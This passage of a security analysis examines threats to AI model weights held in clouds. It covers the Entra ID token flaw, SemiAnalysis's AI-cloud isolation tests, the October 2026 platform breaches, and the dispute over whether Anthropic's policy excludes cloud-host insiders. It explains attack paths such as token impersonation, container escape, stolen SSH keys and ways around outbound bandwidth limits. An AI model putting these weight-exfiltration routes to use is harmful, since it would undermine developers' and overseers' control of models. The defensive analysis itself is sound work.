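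If the hardware works as intended, a crash dump of the signing software should no longer contain the key. An intruder who took over that software might still be able to use the hardware to sign false tokens. Microsoft therefore also announced in April 2025 that it had moved the consumer signing service into confidential virtual machines and was moving the one for Entra ID (Microsoft, 2025). According to Microsoft, about 95 percent of Entra ID's signing machines had moved by November.

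In the same update, Microsoft said its standard software checked more than 94 percent of the Entra ID tokens used within the company. Other code checked the rest, which leaves room for the kind of mistake the Exchange developers made. Microsoft also limited the scope of many types of key and adopted a two-year retention policy for central security logs.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of its security programme's objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the work to isolate credentials between environments is 98.7 percent done. These figures, which are Microsoft's own, describe a much stronger system than the one that accepted the 2016 key. But they mostly measure how widely Microsoft has installed its controls, and can't show whether a service has an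 undiscovered flaw.

### The service-token flaw of 2025

*One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes one such flaw, made public in September 2025, in the tokens that Microsoft's services use internally when they act for a user. Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found that an old interface to Entra ID did not properly check which customer such a token came from. He could therefore have used a token from his own test organisation to impersonate any user in another organisation, including its most powerful administrators.

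Mollema believes the flaw could have given an attacker control of every organisation that used Entra ID, except probably those in separate national clouds. The attacker could then have reached each organisation's email and files, and anything it ran on Azure. Customers' own login rules couldn't block this, because the tokens bypassed them.

An attacker could have read the customer's directory of users, permissions and devices without leaving any record in the customer's logs. Changes would usually have produced a log entry, but it would have looked as though one of the customer's own administrators had made them. Mollema later found a small inconsistency in these entries and published a way to search for it.

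Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025. Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later and added further restrictions on 6 August. Mollema tested the flaw only on organisations he had permission to use, and Microsoft found no misuse in its internal records. Customers can't fully confirm that there was no misuse because their own logs would not have recorded an attacker who only read the directory.

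Practical 365 points out that the flaw went unnoticed throughout the security programme Microsoft started after Storm-0558. Better key storage would not have stopped someone from exploiting it, since Mollema didn't need to steal a signing key. In both cases, a service accepted a token without checking whose accounts the token was authorised to access.

Entra ID has had further problems since then. According to Markovic (2026), in *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)*, Microsoft patched a critical flaw in August 2026 that could let attackers run their own code and that attackers had reportedly already used. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*, reports a breach that exposed administrators' email addresses and information about customers' Entra setups. An attacker could use these details to choose whom to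 deceive, but could not get into an account with them alone.

### Model weights behind the same login system

An outsider with a forged token doesn't trigger a lockbox request or a rule that requires two engineers to approve an action, because the token makes them look like one of the customer's own users or a trusted service. A log limited to staff access would probably not record the intrusion either.

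No public evidence shows that anyone used the stolen key or the 2025 flaw to take model weights. What follows is an inference from how the permissions work.

Suppose a developer keeps encrypted weights in Azure storage and the key in Azure's key service, with Entra ID controlling access to both. An intruder who impersonated the developer's top administrator could give themselves permission to download and decrypt the weights, as could someone who had stolen that administrator's account.

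An external key manager might also approve the decryption, but it would at least keep a record outside Microsoft's control. A rule that releases the key only to attested software would give better protection, but only if the intruder can't change the rule. The developer should therefore control that rule through a separate login system.

The State Department's method of detection might work better for weights than for email. Many programs may legitimately open a mailbox, but perhaps only one serving program needs to read a weights file, so a read by any other program should trigger an alert. State noticed Storm-0558 about a month after the intrusion began, and revoking the key then still protected the emails that the group had not yet read. But a thief could copy a whole model in minutes, probably before anyone responded to an alert.

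If the developer limited outgoing transfers to ten megabits per second, copying a 141-gigabyte model would take about 31 hours instead. This would work only if the impersonated administrator could not remove the limit.

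## The AI-cloud breaches and tests of 2026

Storm-0558 broke into one of the world's largest cloud providers. In 2026 attackers also hit a series of much smaller companies that host AI. Earlier that year, the research firm SemiAnalysis had used well-known weaknesses to find information about other customers at several AI clouds.

### How AI clouds manage customers' machines

Most AI clouds are young. Fireworks AI, for example, was founded in 2022 and runs models for more than 10,000 customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent GPUs from AI clouds (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, SemiAnalysis).

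These companies often rent out whole servers and give the customer root (administrator) access. The provider still has to set up, monitor and repair the machines. It may do this through management chips, monitoring software shared by all its customers, and its own login key, which it leaves on each machine.

Building a safe system for running customers' programs takes time. CoreWeave, one of the larger AI clouds, needed years and a big team to build its own, according to vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). Providers with small operations teams often assemble theirs from existing software while rushing to earn revenue from their GPUs. Only a handful of the AI clouds in the SemiAnalysis study automatically tracked new security bulletins. Most of the others installed fixes monthly or less often.

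Leading AI developers reduce the risk by renting whole clusters and generally giving the provider's operators only read access to their systems.

### What SemiAnalysis tested

From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. They used the clusters as a customer would and looked for weaknesses that were already public, some for more than three years.

#### One customer reaching another

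In the worst case, a provider used Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a group of machines, to run several customers' programs on the same servers. Its version of Kubernetes was more than two years out of date, the network rules did not properly separate customers, and the program that manages each server was reachable from the public internet. The testers found three possible ways to run code in another customer's area. They built one of these attacks in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second account of their own.

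One of the real customers on those servers was a well-known company selling access to open models. Other customers could have read its users' prompts or changed the answers they received. Changed answers are especially dangerous for users whose coding agents run commands without asking, because an attacker could take over their computers.

At several other providers, the testers broke out of a container, which shares its host's operating system. They used a 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's container software that NVIDIA had already fixed. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so the testers gained root access to the virtual machine but not to the physical server. They did not try to go further.

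Two providers had misconfigured InfiniBand, the fast network that connects AI servers. Partition keys control which machines on the network can reach each other, and both providers had left customers in a default partition. The testers saw 532 machine names and endpoints at one provider, some belonging to other customers, and 80 machines at the other.

#### Reaching the provider's own systems

Other findings concern the tools that provider staff use. One provider gave customers a monitoring dashboard that was supposed to show only their own machines, but the dashboard relied on a single access key that could read every customer's metrics and logs. The testers used the key to see project names, storage use, GPU activity and statistics from inference software.

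The second InfiniBand provider confirmed that one of its own keys gave root access to every server in the cluster without a password. The testers did not steal this key, but anyone who did, or any employee allowed to use it, could have read anything on the servers.

A third weakness involves NVIDIA's BlueField, a network card with its own processor and operating system. Providers use it to separate customers' networks, much as Amazon uses its Nitro Cards. By default, BlueField trusts its server's administrator, and a customer who rents a whole server is that administrator. The testers checked only a handful of providers for this and found at least one server where a customer could reach the card. Wiping the server's disk between customers does not wipe the card, so one customer's tampering could affect the next.

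#### Whose data was reachable

The testers could reach the information of customers including banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies. Much of this information was metadata, such as machine names and activity levels. Nanos and colleagues do not report copying any customer's weights, but the flaw that let them run code in another customer's area could have exposed any weights held on the affected machines.

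### How providers and software makers replied

Every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify one within the testers' 90-day deadline. The provider whose systems exposed the intelligence agency took about a week. When others were slow, silent or confrontational, SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors. After an earlier round of tests, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword a sentence about visible machines. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the month of the test.

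The study does not name the providers responsible for its worst findings, and it describes only weaknesses that were already public. It usually refers to "one provider" or "multiple providers" rather than giving the number out of 25 that had each fault, so it gives weak support for the "most" in its title. The test clusters may also have been more or less secure than the providers' usual ones. Providers knew that SemiAnalysis would rate them and had reason to supply their best clusters, but one blamed a missing InfiniBand key on the rush to deliver the test machines.

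vCluster makes the Kubernetes software that the worst provider used. It replied that the provider had ignored its documentation, which tells companies with outside customers to give each one separate servers. SemiAnalysis agrees. vCluster also says it helped the provider move to a safer design before the study appeared.

That defence is fair, though vCluster released its separate-server option for general use only in August 2025, and the provider's software was already more than two years old when SemiAnalysis tested it. The provider may have chosen its design before the safer option existed. NVIDIA's defence for BlueField is weaker because the unsafe setting is the default.

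### The October attacks

Criminals soon attacked similar companies. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), written for the security company Wiz, lists nine that disclosed incidents in October. Updates in early November added NVIDIA's Brev and two others. Some of the listed companies make coding tools and don't rent out GPUs.

| Company | Date | Provider privilege taken | Customer data or machines exposed | Still unknown |
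|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI, first intrusion | Discovered 6 October | Internal credentials | Stored keys, account and billing details; for some accounts, datasets and incomplete weights | How the attackers got the credentials |
| Fireworks AI, second intrusion | 24 October | Access to development machines through an outside cloud host | Further customer data | Who was responsible |
| Andromeda | 9 October | Read and McCarthy do not say | Attackers sought stored keys | Read and McCarthy give no technical details |
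| Lightning AI | 15 October | Credentials | Attackers sought stored keys | Read and McCarthy do not give the extent |
| Railway | 20–21 October | Access to several internal systems and the ability to decrypt stored data | Stored settings and keys from at most 1.85 percent of workspaces, about 100,000 | How much theft followed |
| NVIDIA Brev | 4–20 October | Login keys for customers' machines | Information on the platform, and possibly the machines | The method and extent of the attack |

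The Railway figures come from the application-hosting company's own *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). Railway had encrypted the customers' stored settings, but the intruder reached systems that could decrypt them. Railway's engineers noticed the intruder six and a half hours after the first exploit.

Most of the attackers seem to have wanted keys to AI services. Thieves resell access to models and leave the victim with the bill, a practice the industry calls LLMjacking. Read and McCarthy traced two stolen business keys to one of the breached companies. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. One was later used to make about 800,000 calls to models on Amazon Bedrock in 30 hours, about 90 percent of which succeeded. Greig cites Google's finding that such fraud has cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day.

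### Fireworks and incomplete weights

Fireworks first said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or inference traffic. It updated its notice on 9 November. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the attackers had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes Fireworks' wording as "secrets, datasets and incomplete models".

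"Incomplete" could mean that the model was only partly trained, in which case it can often still run, or that some of its files were missing, in which case it may not. Accounts of the Andromeda, Lightning AI and Brev incidents mention keys and credentials but not weights.

In the second intrusion, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines and used that access to run a program on them. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. Fireworks' customers therefore depended on the security of a cloud provider they may not have known about.

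Fireworks says its inference service stores no prompts or outputs by default and that it has no evidence of a leak from that service (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). But Notion, which makes workplace software, found transcripts of its customers' AI chats in the exposed data. Notion had uploaded them to Fireworks as a dataset for a separate job that classified how people used its AI, so the default against storing inference prompts didn't protect them. The exposure affected under 1 percent of workspaces, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

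Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity Monday* that some AI providers advertising zero data retention did not practise it, and that OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, removed 125 such listings.

Fireworks also held keys to its customers' own systems. Uber says an attacker used valid credentials belonging to its AI vendor to read drivers' licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. The coding company Cursor says a key it had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, which led to a tampered software extension that Cursor distributed for about 11 hours. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the incidents at all three companies.

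### Brev's login keys

Developers use NVIDIA's Brev platform to work on rented cloud machines. NVIDIA told affected customers that someone had gained unauthorised access to Brev and may have exposed their information, including SSH keys that Brev had set up, according to Tom's Hardware (*NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*).

SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine, uses pairs of keys. The machine keeps a list of public keys and admits anyone who can prove they hold a matching private key. If a platform keeps a private key, anyone who steals it can log in from anywhere that can connect to the machine.

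Such a login would look genuine, and the customer wouldn't get an approval request. Disk encryption wouldn't help, because a running machine decrypts files for logged-in users. If the key gave administrator rights, the thief could copy model weights from the disk or memory.

NVIDIA replaced the affected keys on customers' machines. This stopped the stolen keys from working, but an intruder who had already logged in could have added another key or left a hidden program. The repair also suggests that Brev could change who was allowed to log in to its customers' machines, which is operator access even if no NVIDIA employee ever misused it.

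NVIDIA says it found no evidence of misuse, which is somewhat reassuring, depending on which records it could check. The company has not published how the attack worked or how far it went, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026). Customers can search their machines' login records from 4 to 20 October for unfamiliar addresses. But an intruder with administrator rights could have edited those records, and customers who have since deleted their machines have probably lost them.

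### An intruder on the hypervisors

NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed a breach on 6 December that went deeper than the SemiAnalysis tests. An attacker used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to reach a container, and malicious code later appeared on some hypervisors. Some customers' virtual machines also communicated with outside addresses. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that the company has not identified the driver version or the flaw.

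NHN Cloud's disclosure suggests that an attack on a container can sometimes reach the layer beneath the virtual machines. It does not show that the intruder read customers' memory or any weights loaded there.

### Missing controls

Public accounts of the October incidents give little information on whether the companies used temporary permissions, second approvers or customer-visible logs of staff access. The companies may have used all three. Only a few cases have direct evidence of a missing control.

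Among the common bad designs that Nanos and colleagues list, the clearest is a provider holding one key to every server. Such a key gives staff standing access, which Microsoft says it has removed for its engineers and which Amazon designed Nitro to make impossible. The list also includes arrangements that let provider employees get privileged access to customers' logs without permission, which a lockbox is meant to prevent. After its breaches, Fireworks tightened its network restrictions and withdrew excess privileges, which implies that some accounts had previously had more access than they needed.

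The largest providers also make basic mistakes. In the SemiAnalysis tests, Azure used an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum. But Azure passed other checks that a lower-rated AI cloud failed. A large provider also usually has more than one barrier between a mistake and a customer's data.

A developer who rents whole servers from an AI cloud can remove the provider's login key and keep the key to the stored weights elsewhere. This would have blocked the kind of access that Brev's stolen keys offered. The provider would still control the management chips and network cards, and the developer would have to do more of the repairs.

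## Claude's weights on other companies' clouds: the 2025 dispute

Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so copies of the weights run in those companies' data centres. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this arrangement broke one of Anthropic's safety promises, and two Anthropic employees replied.

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards the company applies as its models become more dangerous. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the stricter of the two sets of safeguards in use and applies to models that could, for example, significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Version 2.2 of the policy, in force from 14 May 2025, required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal such a model's weights.

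### Habryka's argument

Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) reasons as follows:

1. The policy lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 must withstand. It makes no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
2. Claude is available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions and had just been announced for Microsoft's Foundry platform. Its weights are therefore probably in many ordinary data centres belonging to all three companies.
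3. A senior executive at one of them could order a team to take the weights. The team would have almost unlimited physical access, for example because it could alter entry logs or redirect the set-up of a new Claude server to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

For the fourth step, Habryka relies partly on the confidential inference paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which calls for protections that most data centres lack. Habryka takes its publication as a sign that Anthropic's providers lacked them too. That inference is plausible, but a general design paper is weak evidence of what particular providers had installed.

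Habryka mainly objected that the policy did not predict what Anthropic would do, and wanted people to pursue forms of governance that don't depend on companies keeping their own promises. Habryka did not consider the arrangement especially reckless. In a postscript, Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than the other two companies', which might let in weaker attackers, but was "really not confident" of this.

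### The chance of a theft

Habryka estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of such work, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. No attempt has become public since then, but a successful theft might stay secret.

The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that such a theft would almost certainly be a felony, could send executives to prison, and would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks, and suggested a situation in which theft might look profitable. If 30 percent of Microsoft's share value depended on having the best model, and stealing Claude's weights raised the chance of that by 10 percentage points, the expected gain would be 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 percent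 of the company's value. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the theft would pay as long as getting caught cost less than 30 percent of the company's value.

Habryka made up these numbers to show that the idea was not absurd, and agreed that theft was a bad bet at the time. He also treated the company as a single decision-maker, but an executive who gave the order would personally risk prison for a gain that went mostly to shareholders.

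### Anthropic's replies

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including clouds. He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named, and agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He could not discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the policy's May 2025 update dealt with the concern.

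Anthropic describes that update as a minor revision to a footnote. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 must withstand. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It defined sophisticated insider risk as risk from an insider who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

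Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same point at more length. He argued that people with authorised access form a natural category, whoever employs them. He said they are hard to defend against, and that the company already has its own reasons to vet them and limit their number. For models at this level, he worried mainly about individual terrorists or small groups, and he did not think theft by a cloud provider would noticeably increase that danger. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

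The two replies are compatible because Anthropic could apply the same safeguards in every cloud while accepting that those safeguards were not meant to stop the people who run the cloud.

### The dispute over wording

Whether Anthropic kept its promise depends first on who counts as an "insider." Participants in the discussion read the word in three ways, which differ in how they treat a cloud executive or technician who can reach the machines but has no permission to see the weights.

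| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Does ASL-3 have to stop this person? | Was the promise kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people with access to the relevant systems | Yes | Only if the person could not extract the weights |
| Anyone with access to systems that process weights | No | Yes, whatever the person could do |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights themselves | Yes | Only if the person could not extract the weights |

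Habryka held the first reading and was 75 percent confident that a neutral judge would agree. The policy supports this reading because it mentions "internal employees" in its list of attackers and because it required Anthropic to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. Habryka also asked Claude and Gemini, which agreed, but this adds little because a chatbot's answer depends heavily on the question's wording.

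The second reading is the most literal reading of the footnote, if an insider can work for another company. Karnofsky cited a definition from the US agency CISA to support a broad meaning of "insider". Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that fewer people would be covered outside Anthropic than inside it.

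He then explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the footnote referred to access to systems. This third reading weakens his original reply, because a data-centre manager at Amazon presumably has no authorisation to see Claude's weights, so the exclusion would not apply to them.

Another participant pointed out that the exclusion could also affect protection against ordinary criminals. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an insider's account. If many technical employees count as sophisticated insiders, a company that can't stop them may also struggle to stop an outsider using one of their accounts.

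Habryka's reading is closer to what most people would take "insider" to mean, and a company that wanted to exclude its hosts could easily have named them. But the footnote is ambiguous, so its wording alone does not prove a violation.

### The dispute over fact

Under the first and third readings, the question is whether a provider could actually extract the weights. One commenter argued that well-run clouds prevent individual operators from bypassing access controls, even inside the data hall, citing Amazon's Nitro servers, which have no staff login and whose design NCC Group had reviewed.

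This is a good reply to the suggestion that an executive could walk up to a machine and read it. It works less well against the attack Habryka described, in which a whole team has management's support. NCC Group's review did not cover physical security, and Amazon's management controls Nitro's software.

Habryka replied that a "mildly sophisticated" team with unlimited access to the hardware could read the weights on a typical rack running Claude. Recent physical attacks on Intel and AMD processors, some using equipment that costs under $1,000, make his claim more believable. Those attacks did not target Amazon's or Google's own AI chips, which also run Claude. Karnofsky guessed that extracting the weights would be quite difficult for people who can log in to the same machines but aren't authorised to access the weights, though he was not confident.

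Habryka is probably right that a determined provider could get the weights, because it controls the building, the network and much of the software that enforces the restrictions. There is much less public evidence that this would be easy or go unnoticed. Anthropic has good reason to keep the details of its defences private, but this means outsiders must rely on its own account of them.

### RAND's five security levels

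A common scale for such promises comes from the American research institute RAND, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five security levels. Each level is defined by the strongest attackers it should be able to stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: the standard operations of leading cyber powers.
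- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

ASL-3 covers organised criminals, as RAND's third level does, but it excludes the insiders with the most access. RAND's text is unclear about who those insiders are. A participant in the dispute searched the text and found that it almost always discusses insider threats in terms of employees, though one passage gives employees only as an example.

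RAND wrote its recommendations for AI developers, so they affect cloud providers mainly through what developers ask of them. The urgent ones include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, authorising fewer people to access them, and using confidential computing to protect weights in use. Selling a model through three clouds in many regions makes the first recommendation harder to follow, because each new location adds machines and people.

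The highest levels have further requirements, including isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing bandwidth, and special hardware that can run a model without releasing its weights. A cloud provider would have to rebuild parts of its data centres to meet them all. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic cites RAND as saying level 5 is "currently not possible" and would likely need government help.

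### Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow unilaterally and unconditionally.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, still uses ASL-3 to describe its stronger safeguards but drops the old lists of required controls as too rigid. It describes protection against most thieves as an aim. The safeguards still address corporate espionage. Sophisticated insiders and attackers such as states using newly discovered flaws are still out of scope, because stopping them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

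Habryka had suggested three fixes, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major computing providers, a different word for the excluded group, or at least a clear definition of "insider". Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording or a revision. The February report defines sophisticated insiders as "insiders" with certain access, which leaves "insider" as unclear as before.

A second report followed in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, says the report leaves the same attackers out of scope and states that no leading AI developer can currently withstand them. According to the summary, the report also warns that the number of possible targets grows as Anthropic adds computing capacity from providers with unevenly developed security. This supports part of Habryka's concern, since a thief can choose the weakest site that holds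 a copy.

Stolen weights may also be worth more now than in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August document describes an internal model apparently more powerful than Anthropic's Mythos models. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic also expects its stricter limits on legitimate access to make theft more attractive.

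### Ten controls and the provider's staff

Both reports list the same ten controls on weights. The last column below is an inference from the short public descriptions.

| Control | What it does | Effect on the cloud provider's own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound data limits | Slow down large transfers from sensitive environments | Depends on who can change the limits |
| Two-person approval | A second employee approves access to weights | Covers requests through Anthropic's system, but not access from beneath it |
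| Approved software only | Blocks other programs on employees' devices | None |
| Hardware security keys | Protect logins against fake websites | None for staff who don't need an Anthropic login |
| Approved devices | Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems with weights | None for staff who bypass the login |
| Storage restrictions | Cloud rules stop anyone writing weights outside Anthropic's perimeter | The provider runs the system that enforces the rules |
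| Short sessions | Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | None, unless staff are using a stolen Anthropic account |
| Network segmentation | Separates systems of different sensitivity | The provider controls the underlying network in its own cloud |
| Central monitoring | Flags unusual activity in combined logs | Detects only what appears in Anthropic's logs |
| Network source rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations | The provider enforces the rules |

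These are sensible defences against criminals and against misuse of Anthropic's own accounts, but none clearly restricts a provider employee with privileged access to the host. The main restraints on that employee are the provider's own systems, such as Nitro or Google's approval rules. The public versions of the reports omit some details, and the August report redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying them.

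In October 2024, Anthropic also listed fake model weights among its non-binding plans for ASL-3. These could catch a provider employee who searched storage without knowing which file was real. But detection would depend on the provider's storage service reporting that someone had opened a fake file.

### Outbound limits

The limit on outgoing data is the control with the most obvious value against someone who has already reached the weights. Copying a file of S bytes over a connection that carries B bits per second takes t = 8S/B seconds. For a one-terabyte model, S is 10¹², which gives:

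- 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, at ten gigabits per second;
- 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days, at ten megabits per second.

Anthropic describes its weights as several terabytes. A four-terabyte model would take 37 days to transfer at the slower speed of ten megabits per second, so security staff would have weeks to notice a steady flow of data. The limit need not interfere with ordinary use, since it allows roughly 300,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at about four bytes each.

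The limit has to apply to the whole environment. If each of 100 servers could send ten megabits per second, a thief could take a different part of the model from each and finish in a little over two hours.

A limit on internet traffic works only if the person copying the weights cannot raise it, and a cloud provider's network engineers might be able to. The provider also owns the neighbouring machines, so a team with management's support could copy the weights to one of them or attach a drive. The limit would not affect either method. Anthropic would need a limit around its own servers that the provider could not change, which is difficult while the provider runs the network switches.

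### Anthropic's current plans

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. The first change shrinks the group that the policy calls sophisticated insiders, at least inside Anthropic. Neither change necessarily restricts a provider that controls the host or network.

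As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims in its safety roadmap to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms. It says these matter more as it builds its own data centres and runs more software directly on whole servers. In its own data centres, Anthropic would no longer have to guard against a cloud provider's staff, but it would have to vet and monitor the technicians itself.

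The roadmap also covers much stronger protection. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security practices and planned to put some inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic used the prototype mostly to test how much such practices would slow down work, and gave little attention to the physical security needed against a dishonest host.

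Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that in February the company was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. By April it had started two projects, but this was not one of them. Another project was a way to verify that an output came from a particular set of weights. This can reveal that someone has replaced or altered a model, but not that someone has copied the weights, because copying doesn't change them.

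### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also depends on other companies' data centres. Its 2024 post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for AI chips that can prove their identity, so that weights could stay encrypted until they reach an approved chip. This would protect against access by the provider's staff more directly than most of Anthropic's ten controls. But OpenAI presented it as a goal for the industry and did not claim that its own providers already worked this way.

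The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale. It recommends level 2 security for models that reach its danger thresholds for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Google mostly runs its Gemini models in its own data centres, so the technicians who maintain the machines work for the company that owns the weights. Those with access to the systems that process weights would count as insiders even if the term covers only a developer's own staff, but not if it requires authorised access to the weights themselves and they lack it.

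A host can also obtain a model without theft, through a contract that gives it rights to the model, as Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI has done.
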